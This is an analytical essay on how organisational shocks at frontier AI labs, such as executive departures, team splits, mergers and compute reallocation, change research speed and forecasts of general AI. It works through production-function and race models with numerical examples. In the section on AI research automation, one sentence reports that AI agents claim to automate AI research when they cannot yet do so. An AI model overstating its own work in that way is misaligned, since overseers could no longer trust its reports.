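# How organisational shocks at frontier AI labs affect AI progress and forecasts of when general AI arrives

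## What an organisational shock is and what it could change

An organisational shock is a sudden change in who works at an AI lab, who leads it, how it divides its teams or how it shares out its resources. At the few companies that build the world's most capable AI systems, founders quit, teams break away, units merge, and executives move computing power from one project to another. Several of these companies are trying to build general AI (AGI, for artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do about the full range of human cognitive work. Anyone who forecasts when general AI will arrive has to decide how much weight to give these shocks.

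Google provided a large example on 5 August 2026. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of its AI lab, Google DeepMind, stopped running the lab day to day and became its chair and the chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over. Jeff Dean, the lab's chief scientist, left after 27 years at Google to found a company with the engineer Sanjay Ghemawat. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, named these people in messages to staff, published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the new company, Discovery Loop, listed two more founders from Google, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Dean and Vinyals had both been technical leads of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models.

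It was unclear what a forecaster should have concluded, because observers disagreed even about whether the change would help or hurt Google. Outsiders quoted in Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) saw the news as a bad sign and expected more people to leave. In Albergotti's *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (2026), a Google executive said the change would speed up the company's AI development. The Information's *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* (2026) said the news didn't mean much, since Kavukcuoglu had already been running the lab.

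### Shocks and ordinary turnover

People leave AI labs all the time, so a resignation is not in itself a shock. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). The wider AI job market also shifts from year to year. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses some 535 million employment records to map moves between firms from 2010 to 2022, and ranks the firms by how central they were in that network. In the United States, an average of 72.6% of the top tenth kept their place from one year to the next, compared with 90.5% in the network for non-AI work. But the ranking includes Walmart and JPMorgan Chase, so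 it is only a loose guide to frontier labs, the companies whose best models are among the world's most capable at the time.

A growing lab can absorb many departures. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by the firm Zeki Data of 20,900 research and advanced-engineering staff at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left. In the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. Zeki also found what it called a net loss in language models and multimodal systems (which handle images or sound as well as text), because specialists in them made up 19.2% of the past year's leavers and 15.6% of its joiners. But with about two joiners for every leaver, those shares imply that DeepMind gained more of these specialists than it lost. Such counts are a poor way to spot a shock because they give a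 new hire the same weight as the technical lead of Gemini.

Departures become a shock when the people leaving are senior or numerous, and go so close together that the lab cannot prepare successors. Where they go also matters. When several well-known researchers changed jobs in June 2026, Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* contrasted Noam Shazeer and John Jumper, who had gone straight from Google to its rivals OpenAI and Anthropic, with the team of the startup Essential AI, whose move to Nvidia was closer to routine consolidation.

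In a split, people who work together leave together, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. Discovery Loop is a smaller case, with four founders who had worked together for between 14 and 30 years, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*. Ordinary turnover scatters people one at a time, whereas a group that splits off stays together elsewhere and needs its own computing power. It often forms a neolab, a new and heavily funded AI research company whose founders usually come from a frontier lab.

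A merger disrupts a lab even if nobody leaves, because two sets of managers, tools and research plans have to become one. Google combined its Brain research team with DeepMind in April 2023, and Pichai promised that this would "significantly accelerate our progress", as reported in *Google's big AI push will combine Brain and DeepMind into one team*.

A change of leader may involve only one person, who may stay at the lab. It differs from the loss of any other employee because a new leader can change what everybody else works on. The change can begin well before it is announced. Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking told Albergotti that the move had been at least a year in the making, and that Gemini duties had passed to Kavukcuoglu during that time.

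A reallocation of compute, the computing power that labs use to train models, run them and do experiments, is the easiest shock to miss from outside because nobody has to resign or change title. A DeepMind engineer told Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, that Google's usual answer to a failing project is "a huge reorg, a reallocation of compute and priorities". A lab can redirect people just as quietly. DeepMind had moved most of the AlphaFold2 paper's authors from that protein structure prediction system to other work within a year, according to a Financial Times report that Nolan cites.

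### From a lab's inputs to a released model

Labs make models more capable with researchers, compute, algorithms and data. Researchers propose changes, use compute to run experiments that test them, and keep what works. This produces algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that yield more capability from the same compute. Forecasters often multiply training compute by the efficiency of the methods and call the product effective compute. By this measure, a lab that doubles the efficiency of its methods gains as much as one that doubles its training compute.

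Some researchers contribute more to AI progress than others. A lab usually has more ideas than compute to test them, so its progress depends a good deal on research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast of AI progress, treats taste separately from coding. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, while faster coding gets experiments running sooner but helps less and less once the lab is short of compute to run them.

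Extra researchers also compete for the same machines and have to coordinate with one another, so adding researchers raises output less than proportionally. This shortfall is called the parallelisation penalty. Because of it, a lab that loses a tenth of its researchers should lose less than a tenth of its output, provided the leavers are typical. The people whose exits make headlines mostly aren't typical. They have judgement about which ideas to pursue and experience of running very large experiments, which Axios contrasts with the knowledge contained in papers or code. Such know-how, held in people's heads and habits, is called tacit knowledge.

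An idea takes months of work to reach a released model. Researchers try changes on small models and combine the successful ones into a recipe. The lab then commits a large cluster of chips to the main training run, trains the resulting model further for particular uses such as coding, and tests it before release. Someone who resigns during testing has already done nearly all their work on that model, so their absence will affect the next model or the one after that.

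Google's trouble with coding gives a rough idea of how long a shock can take to show in a lab's released models. A DeepMind engineer told Nolan that the mistakes began in the summer of 2025, when the company was preoccupied with protecting search traffic and beating OpenAI on chat. Late that year, its Gemini 3 model still outperformed every rival. By August 2026, Google had missed the announced release dates for the successor, Gemini 3.5 Pro. Its strongest released model ranked behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's capability index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The delay was therefore about a year. This is one engineer's account, given with hindsight, and it concerns a misjudged priority rather than a resignation. Still, a forecaster who judges a shock by the models released in the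 next few months will mostly be judging work that the lab did before the shock.

Gemini 3.5 Pro was already late when Hassabis stepped back, so the overhaul cannot have caused that delay and may have partly resulted from it. If labs tend to reorganise when they are already falling behind, a lab that does badly after a shock might well have done badly without one.

### The lab, the frontier and the date

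A shock can slow a lab without slowing the frontier, which is the highest capability that any lab has reached at a given date, or changing the expected date of general AI. Suppose lab A is on course to reach some level of capability in January and lab B in April, which gives A a three-month lead over B. Then a group of A's researchers leaves, which delays A by six months.

| What happens | A reaches the level | B reaches the level | Effect on the frontier |
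|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | January | April | none |
| A loses six months | July | April | three months later |
| A loses six months; its leavers join B and save B two months | July | February | one month later |
| A loses six months; its leavers join B and save B four months | July | December | one month earlier |

Lab A does badly in every row except the first. The frontier is delayed by three months at most, because B reaches the same point in April whatever happens to A. In the last row, the frontier advances a month earlier. If the walkout had happened at B instead, and the people who left had gone on to do something else, the frontier's timing would not have changed.

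This does not yet give a date for general AI, which may arrive years after AI reaches the level in the table, and A might recover in that time. A month gained or lost now could disappear entirely if the final steps are held up by a lack of chip factories and power supplies. It could instead grow if AI systems take over more of the research and an early gain speeds up later ones.

Forecasters use "timeline" to mean a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, usually given as a probability distribution. The update in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* moved the median date for the full automation of coding by roughly three to five years, mainly because its creators had changed how they modelled the automation of AI research. These distributions are also wide. One of the creators, after adjusting the model's output by judgement, put the tenth percentile in mid-2027, the median in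 mid-2032 and the ninetieth percentile in 2085. A delay of one to three months at the frontier is small compared with that spread, but it could still decide which company gets there first.

### Why the effect could go either way

Organisational shocks could slow progress by disrupting teams. Research programmes depend on trust, institutional knowledge and long collaboration, and departures interrupt projects and unsettle the people who stay, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) adds that leading researchers rarely stay anywhere long, so every frontier lab keeps losing operational understanding while it takes in new staff. If a group leaves to start its own lab, compute that might have gone to one large experiment may be split between two smaller ones. The two labs also duplicate work that one team could have done for both. Secrecy makes this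 duplication worse, because a newcomer who cannot read a result has to find it again. Nolan notes, for example, that DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers.

Those who expect shocks to speed up progress point to talent dispersal, the spread of researchers who worked together in one lab across several. These researchers take tacit knowledge with them. According to Zeki, 60% of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Their former colleagues still know much of what they knew, so the field may end up with the same expertise at two labs instead of one. Li and colleagues offer some support, but it is indirect because they studied firms' market value, which is very different from research output. When a firm's position in the network of AI hiring improved by one standard deviation, its market value (measured so as to include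 debt) was about 2.3% higher the following year, after allowing for the size of its AI workforce.

New companies also add competitors, which try other approaches and push the established labs to move faster. They may avoid bureaucracy too. On their website, quoted by GeekWire, Discovery Loop's founders imagine a handful of people doing research faster and better than today's massive teams, though they were pitching a company that had no staff or office.

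The last argument for a speed-up is that a lab may move faster once it has lost the people who argue for delay. Departures lean towards people with a background in safety research, according to *Pathways to AGI*. The paper instead concludes that safety research done elsewhere will have little direct effect on OpenAI's models. Releasing a model sooner also doesn't necessarily mean that the lab learned to build it sooner.

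Another view is that shocks change very little. Large labs have capable deputies, as Google had in Kavukcuoglu. Compute may limit research more tightly than staff numbers do, and Google kept its chips and data centres. Where rivals are close behind, losing months at one lab barely slows progress at the frontier.

A shortage of compute would protect a lab from only some losses of staff. If experiments are the scarce resource, a lab can lose many people with little effect, but losing a few with exceptional research taste does more harm, because every badly chosen experiment wastes scarce compute. A split that takes compute away, or a reallocation that leaves the right project short of it, would do the most harm. On this reasoning, Dean's exit did Google little harm if he had already become less central to Gemini, as internal talk reported by The Information had it, and considerably more if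 he was still choosing its experiments.

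## Models of a single lab: what losing staff or compute should cost

How much Dean's exit slowed Google's research depends on how people and compute combine to produce it. Economists describe such combinations with a production function, a formula that calculates output from the quantity of each input. AI forecasters mostly use these functions to estimate how fast a lab would go if AI systems gave it vastly more labour. The same formulas can also give a rough estimate of how much a lab would slow down after a staff walkout or the loss of a cluster of chips.

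### From people and chips to research speed

Labour here covers all research work, from having an idea to writing the code that tests it. Experiment compute is the part of a lab's computing power that goes into those tests, as opposed to training the final model or serving customers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, join the two in a standard formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

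$$F(C, L) = \left(\gamma\, C^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)\, L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

$F$ is effective research effort, $C$ is experiment compute and $L$ is labour. The weight $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When $\sigma$ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so a lab short of people can make up much of the loss by running more experiments, and a lab short of chips can do so by choosing its experiments more carefully. When $\sigma$ is below 1, they are complements, and plenty of one helps little without the other. At 0, output depends entirely on whichever input is scarcer. At exactly 1, the formula above would divide by zero, so the simpler Cobb-Douglas formula, $C^{\gamma} L^{1-\gamma}$, replaces it.

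Research effort then improves the lab's algorithms at this rate:

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F(C, L)^{\lambda}$$

$A$ is the quality of the algorithms, $\dot{A}$ is how fast it rises, and $\theta$ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent $\phi$ describes how past progress affects new progress. When it is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. The parallelisation penalty is $\lambda$, which is at most 1. With a $\lambda$ of 0.75, a lab that doubles both its staff and its compute makes progress 1.68 times as fast.

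### What an example lab would lose

In a lab where $\sigma$ is 1, $\gamma$ is two-thirds and $\lambda$ is three-quarters, research speed is proportional to $L^{0.25} \times C^{0.5}$. These values are illustrative but not far from those forecasters use.

If 10% of the staff leave, speed falls to $0.9^{0.25}$ of its previous level, a loss of 2.6%. The loss is small because the labour exponent is small. This estimate assumes that the leavers are average and that the remaining staff can use the lab's compute. If the lab loses 10% of its compute instead, speed falls to $0.9^{0.5}$ of its previous level, a loss of about 5%. Losing compute slows the lab more only because the example gives compute twice labour's exponent. Someone who thinks people matter more than chips could give labour the larger exponent, which would reverse the order.

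Now suppose the lab splits into two equal halves that share nothing. Each has half the people and half the compute, so it runs at $0.5^{0.75}$, or about 59%, of the old speed. Work that would have taken a year takes about 20 months. The slowdown depends only on the sum of the two exponents, 0.75. If the exponents summed to 1, each half would run at half speed.

If the halves share every result and never repeat each other's work, their speeds add up to about 119% of the original lab's. This would mean that the split made research faster, which is a bit suspicious. The figure depends on the parallelisation penalty arising only within each company. That could be true of approvals and queues, but a large lab also gets less from extra researchers because they pursue the same ideas, and they would keep doing so in separate companies. Two companies that shared everything would also need many of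 the meetings that the split had removed. So 119% is more of an upper limit than an estimate, and the gain disappears if about a third of each half's work duplicates the other's.

The results above assume $\sigma = 1$. The value of $\sigma$ hardly matters for a small loss of staff unless it is close to 0, but it matters a great deal for a mass walkout. The table shows how much research speed the lab loses at different values of $\sigma$, with the example's other values unchanged.

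| Elasticity of substitution ($\sigma$) | 10% of staff leave | 50% leave | 90% leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (substitutes) | 2.5% | 14% | 30% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.6% | 16% | 44% |
| 0.5 (complements) | 2.7% | 19% | 65% |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 7.6% | 41% | 82% |

The bottom row assumes that staff and compute were in exact balance beforehand. If the lab had more researchers than its compute could support, the first departures would not slow its research.

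### How far compute can replace people

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate $\sigma$ from how labs respond to prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If labs responded by buying far more compute per employee, that suggests they can use one in place of the other. The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese lab DeepSeek. The estimate was 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are easy to substitute for each other.

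The second version measures compute differently, because experiments at close to full scale need more of it as models grow. It counts how many near-frontier experiments a lab can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute in its training runs, adjusted for what smaller experiments can teach. This version's estimate was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which amounts to perfect complements. Using nearly the same data, the first version implies that compute can easily replace researchers, while the second implies that it can't replace them at all.

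Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant over time, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Their headcounts mix researchers with sales and operations staff, and many of their wage figures come from job adverts and salary websites. In a later online discussion, Whitfill accepted that the cost of growing a workforce very quickly could also distort the results, because the method assumes that labs can hire freely at the going wage.

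This last problem is especially relevant to shocks, because the estimates describe labs that chose to change their mix of people and chips over years. A lab that loses a team in a week can't quickly redesign its research programme around the spare chips, so its elasticity over the first few months is probably lower than the true long-run figure. Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, have since concluded that the debate relies on less reliable data than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve that data.

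Before anyone had estimates, forecasters asked researchers for their guesses. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) records interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that each employee was replaced by 30 digital copies that could each think 30 times as fast. This would give the lab 900 times as much labour, while compute for experiments kept growing at its usual rate. The interviewees guessed that AI progress would go 2 to 20 times as fast, and most said the main constraint would be how long experiments take to run. One pointed out that the lab already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips.

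If a single exponent on labour held across that range, these guesses would put it between 0.10 and 0.44. Losing 10% of staff would then reduce speed by between 1.1% and 4.5%, a range that includes the example lab's 2.6%. This is weak evidence, because it rests on the guesses of five people whom the interviewers found through their own networks. One researcher among them thought that a company of AI workers could gain a lot by fixing poor communication and misplaced incentives, but also suspected that most progress comes from exceptional experiments that labs run anyway, however badly they are managed. If so, a messy reorganisation does little damage unless it stops one of those experiments.

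Later interviews were mostly about when AI would take over research tasks. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, found substantial disagreement on the date. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers’ Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from frontier labs and universities in August and September 2025, when AI systems had not yet recursively improved themselves. All of these interviews predate the AI research assistants labs were using in 2026, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

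### The SlowCorp thought experiment

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) presents a thought experiment about an extreme loss of labour. NormalCorp, an imagined future frontier lab, has 4,000 employees and a year to work. SlowCorp has the same total compute but only a week to use it, and none of its 800 employees is better than NormalCorp's median researcher. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved.

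The exercise is meant to shed light on a third company, AutomatedCorp, which has 200,000 world-class workers, all working 50 times as fast as NormalCorp's. The argument is that if a big cut in labour greatly slows a lab, a big increase should speed one up by a similar factor. Greenblatt's best guess for AutomatedCorp is a speed-up of around 20 times.

For a lab that loses people, the relevant comparison is between SlowCorp and NormalCorp, though most of that gap comes from time rather than staff. Greenblatt and Lifland treat a fivefold cut in headcount as roughly a threefold cut in effective labour, because of the parallelisation penalty, whereas the cut in time is 50-fold. If the two cuts together reduce progress tenfold, and we ignore the drop in quality, losing 10% of staff would slow progress by about 3% and losing four-fifths would slow it by about 40%. These figures are guesses based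 on another guess, but they are similar to the other estimates.

Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several reasons why cutting labour might not mirror adding it:

- **Size.** The parallelisation penalty gets worse as a lab grows. They allow for this by using an exponent of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 employees, and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. On those exponents a lab of 2,000 people that loses a tenth of them loses 7% of its effective labour, whereas one of 50,000 loses only 3%. A neolab should therefore suffer more than Google from the same proportional walkout.
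- **Start-up time.** People get less than a fiftieth of a year's work done in a week, because they need time to get going. The reply is to ignore such costs or give SlowCorp two weeks, and to remember that a 50-year project might also beat 50 one-year projects.
- **Top talent.** SlowCorp loses its best people, while AutomatedCorp only raises everybody else to their level. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that this might make the comparison lopsided. They could have fixed it by making AutomatedCorp's best researchers superhuman, but thought that this would make the example harder to picture.
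- **Balance.** Labs may already split their money sensibly between chips and salaries. A wheat farmer with 100 times less water loses most of the crop, but one with 100 times more gains very little. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much, since the compute available for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years without making either input useless, and labs can't simply pay for much faster or better employees.
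- **Saturation.** Labs may already be using their compute about as well as anyone could. To this Greenblatt replies with imaginary aliens who think 50 times more slowly than humans. They could say the same about their own labs, and they would be wrong.

These objections mostly apply to the jump to AutomatedCorp. Someone could accept all of them and still expect SlowCorp to do terribly. If the objections about talent and balance are right, losing staff is even more serious, because a lab would lose more from a cut than it would gain from an equal increase.

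### Losing the best people

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 can help estimate the effect of losing someone like Dean or Shazeer, because it separates how many researchers a lab has from how good they are. It first adds human and AI coders on each coding task. It then combines the tasks as strong complements, so that fast work on one can't make up for slow work on another, and raises the total to a power of about 0.5 to account for the parallelisation penalty. It combines this coding labour with experiment compute to get experiment throughput, the rate at which the lab completes experiments. The elasticity of substitution between the two is about 0.87, which makes them slight complements. Finally, it multiplies throughput by research taste.

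In the model, a lab's taste is the average over its researchers. The median researcher has a taste of 1 and the best in a thousand has 3.7 (its creators later raised this to about 4), on a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail. Taste multiplies everything else, so a lab whose average taste drops by 10% loses 10% of its research effort. Extra chips reduce the loss only if the lab can use them to run more experiments.

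Losing a single star has little effect because taste is averaged across the lab. In a lab of 1,000 researchers, losing the best one lowers average taste by about 0.2%, losing the best ten lowers it by 1.9%, and losing the best hundred lowers it by about 11%. With the example lab's 2.6% slowdown from the smaller headcount included, losing the best tenth slows research by about 13%, five times as much as losing an average tenth.

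The figure for one star is hard to believe because top researchers also set directions for everybody else. The model's creators accept this point and had meant to replace the average with something better, but ran out of time. A faithful version would have to track how much compute each person controls. At the opposite extreme, one person with a taste of 3.7 picks every experiment in the lab. If a median researcher took over, research effort would fall by 73%. If the successor came from the top 1% of the staff, it would fall by at most 28%. With the same spread of talent, one departure could therefore reduce research effort by anywhere from 0.2% to 73%, depending on how much that person decided and who takes over. Only studies of real departures can narrow this range.

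Taste probably also loses value as methods change, because researchers build it by watching what works. That would shrink both the old lab's loss and the new employer's gain over time.

### From lost speed to lost time

A forecaster needs a delay in weeks or months, not a percentage of speed, and for that the growth of the lab matters more than the details of its production function. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, from February 2026, makes this easy to see. Thomas Kwa wrote it for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, after finding the AI Futures Model too complex and too sensitive to a few assumptions. It has eight parameters instead of 33:

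$$\dot{S} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{1-\beta}$$

$S$ is the efficiency of the lab's software and $f$ is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. The $L$ humans spread their work over the remaining share, $1-f$. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ give the returns to labour and compute, and $\beta$ sets how quickly further improvements get harder. As training compute and software efficiency increase, $f$ rises towards 1 along an S-shaped curve but never reaches it.

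Kwa assumed that $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ add up to between 0.8 and 1, and that labour's share of that sum is between 0.12 and 0.35. He described these values as educated guesses. Under those assumptions, losing 10% of its staff slows a lab's research by between 1% and 3.6%, and losing 10% of its compute slows it by between 5% and 9%.

He then varied one parameter at a time to see how far it moved the median date at which AI does 99% of AI research and development. The two that mattered most were $\beta$ and the speed at which better models lead to more automation. Labour's share made little difference because human labour, automation and compute are all growing so quickly that their relative weights hardly matter. Kwa varied the weight on labour, not the number of people, and his model has no separate term for research taste, so the result doesn't imply that staff are unimportant or show what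 happens when a lab loses its best people.

Fast growth keeps most of the delays short. Kwa assumes that human labour doubles and compute grows 2.6-fold each year until 2029. At those rates, the example lab's research speed would grow by about 92% a year. A 2.6% loss of speed would put the lab about two weeks behind its old schedule if it kept growing at the same rate afterwards. Losing a tenth of its compute would put it a month behind, and losing the best tenth of its researchers about two and a half months. If the lab split into two halves that shared nothing, each would end up between nine and ten months behind.

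These delays cover only research. A lab with less compute also trains smaller models, and one that has just lost its best people may struggle to recruit. Slower growth would lengthen the delays. Kwa assumes that in 2030 staff will grow by 10% a year and compute will double, which would stretch the two-week delay to nearly four weeks. Automation shortens the delays, because it makes research speed grow faster than the example assumes.

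### Whether AI workers cushion departures

AI now does much of the work at frontier labs, which might make people easier to replace. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and reported in November 2026 that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use, with a lot of uncertainty, and that Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public version. Some modellers had expected less, including Greenblatt, who predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

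But a big speed-up from AI makes a lab less exposed to departures only if AI labour adds to human labour rather than multiplying it. Whitfill and Wu consider a future AI that can fully replace a researcher, so total labour is the number of humans plus the number of AI copies. If the example lab had 1,000 researchers and 9,000 such copies, losing 100 researchers would remove 1% of its labour and about 0.25% of its speed. In Kwa's formula, by contrast, AI makes each human more productive by doing some of their tasks. When 10% of the humans leave, $L/(1-f)$ falls by 10% and the lab loses the same 2.6% of its speed, whatever share $f$ of the tasks AI does.

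Anthropic in 2026 looked much more like the second case. Its staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI's help, not through fully autonomous contributions, according to Infobae. METR also concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Earlier, in June, Anthropic had described a larger role for its models, putting humans' share of decisions about research direction in the single digits, The Decoder reported. That could be compatible with METR's finding if the few decisions left to humans are the ones that matter most.

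Kwa (2026) roughly estimates how much each researcher's output has grown. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of their time and AI helped with nothing else, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8 times as much research per person. Kwa's central guess was about 2.5, and the figure could be closer to 2 if AI writes wordier code than people do. By this measure, a lab could lose more than half of its researchers and still do as much research labour as before AI. This would do little to help it keep up with its rivals, which have AI assistants too.

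AI also replaces some people much better than others. In October 2026, David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI asked *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* and answered "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, explains why partial automation may not help a lab much. If many hard-to-remove bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speed-up in the work suited to AI would speed up research overall only a little, because the slowest part limits the whole. Losing the people who do that slowest part would then hurt a lab most.

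AI does far better when a computer can score the answer. Anthropic gave nine AI agents a research problem in which a strong model has to learn from a weaker one's imperfect labels. The score runs from 0, for no improvement on the weak model, to 1, for matching a strong model trained on correct labels. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The AI agents reached 0.97 within five days, for roughly $18,000. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the humans only tuned existing methods, but a lab that lost the people who do this kind of work could probably replace them with AI quickly.

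AI probably softens the loss of an engineer who runs well-defined experiments much more than the loss of someone who decides which experiments are worth running. Making AI more efficient won't necessarily change that. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates improvements that get more AI work out of each chip from improvements that let AI do tasks only humans could do before. Research tasks are complements in that model, so a lab with unlimited AI coding would still have to wait for the people who do the remaining tasks. Losing those people may well hurt a lab more than it used to, since each of their decisions now directs more work.

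Replacing people with AI also makes a lab more vulnerable to losing compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the compute that runs AI workers and the compute for experiments as separate inputs drawn from the same stock of chips. In the example lab, a 10% cut in compute slows research by about 5% if humans do the research. If AI copies did all of it, the same cut would also remove a tenth of the workforce and slow research by 7.6%.

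## Models of several labs: when one lab's delay moves the arrival date

General AI arrives when the first lab builds it. A lab that loses the best tenth of its researchers might fall two and a half months behind schedule. That could delay general AI by the same amount, by a few days or not at all, depending on how close the lab's rivals are, how much they were learning from it and how they react.

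### The earliest of several dates

If every lab's finishing date is known, as in the earlier example of labs A and B, a delay at the leader moves the arrival date by at most its lead over the second lab, and a delay at any other lab changes nothing. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, quote the biologist Peter Medawar's view that Watson and Crick had a very small lead in the race for the structure of DNA. He thought that if they had failed, somebody else, probably Linus Pauling, would almost certainly have found it very soon.

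Leads at the AI frontier have been short too. The top spot on Epoch AI's capability index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model held it for about seven weeks, The Decoder reports. If a rival made the next top model, the field would have reached the old leader's level about seven weeks later had the old leader never been released. A shock that hit every American lab at once could delay progress longer. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. These figures compare released models, so they are only a rough guide to who is ahead in research.

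Nobody knows the dates in advance, though. A common way to allow for this is to give each lab a hazard rate, the rate per year at which it succeeds if it hasn't already. Suppose labs A, B and C have hazard rates of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.15, and one lab's luck has no bearing on another's. The rates then add up, a property that Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, used to model competition for an invention. The average wait for the first success is one divided by the total:

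$$\frac{1}{0.30 + 0.25 + 0.15} = 1.43 \text{ years}$$

If a shock halves A's rate, the total rate falls to 0.55 and the average wait for general AI rises to 1.82 years, a delay of 4.7 months. A's own average wait doubles from 3.3 years to 6.7, so the other two labs keep the delay to general AI to just over a tenth of A's own. Halving the rate of C, the weakest lab, delays general AI by about two months, though a delay at C would have had no effect if the labs' dates were known.

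The two treatments differ because, under a constant hazard rate, past work doesn't give a lab a lead. A lab that has worked for three years is no more likely to succeed tomorrow than one that started this morning. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues point out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that no firm can pull ahead under these conditions, so it isn't really a race. Every lab adds to the chance of an early success, and slowing any of them lowers that chance.

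The lottery model also puts the labs much too far apart. If A succeeds first, another two and a half years pass on average before B or C does, which is hard to reconcile with labs overtaking one another every few months. Most of the uncertainty about general AI is probably shared, because nobody knows how hard it is to build or how much compute it needs, and every lab would be delayed if it proved harder or needed more compute than expected. Shared uncertainty can spread the arrival date over decades without widening the gaps between labs. The model with known dates is therefore the better guide to how much rivals limit the effect of one lab's delay on the arrival date, even when that date is very uncertain. The lottery model would be better if general AI depended on a rare idea that one lab might find years before the others.

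### A rule for forecasters

Both treatments follow the same rule. The expected delay to general AI is the chance that the affected lab would have been first, multiplied by the average delay that its rivals don't absorb:

$$E[\text{delay}] = P(\text{A first}) \times E[\min(d, g)]$$

Here $d$ is the delay at lab A, and $g$ is the gap between A and the next lab in the cases where A would have won. In the lottery, A has a 0.30/0.70, or 43%, chance of being first. When it would have been first, halving its rate delays the first arrival by an average of 10.9 months. Multiplying that by 43% gives 4.7 months, as before. A temporary setback matters less. If A did nothing for six months and then resumed its old rate, the first arrival would be delayed by an average of 2.3 months.

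A forecaster who thinks the labs share much of their uncertainty needs to assume shorter gaps between them. Suppose lab A has a 40% chance of being first, and its lead in those cases is equally likely to be one, three or nine months. If a shock then delays A by six months, general AI arrives one, three or six months later, because a rival gets there first when A's lead is shorter than its delay. Those delays average 3.3 months, and multiplying by 40% gives an expected delay of 1.3 months. If the shock delayed A by a whole year, the expected delay would rise only to 1.7 months, because a rival would already have got there in the cases where A's lead was one or three months. A shock that delayed A by two and a half months would delay general AI by about 24 days on average.

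The chance of being first has to be A's chance before the shock. Using its lower post-shock chance would count the damage twice and understate the shock's importance.

### When labs learn from each other

The rule assumes that a shock at A doesn't change its rivals' dates. But if rivals have been learning from A, its delay slows them down too, and if they hire the people who left A, that speeds them up. The table continues the example of a six-month delay at A, with invented but plausible sizes for each effect.

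| Effect on rivals | If A would have been first (40%) | If a rival would have been first (60%) | Expected change in arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
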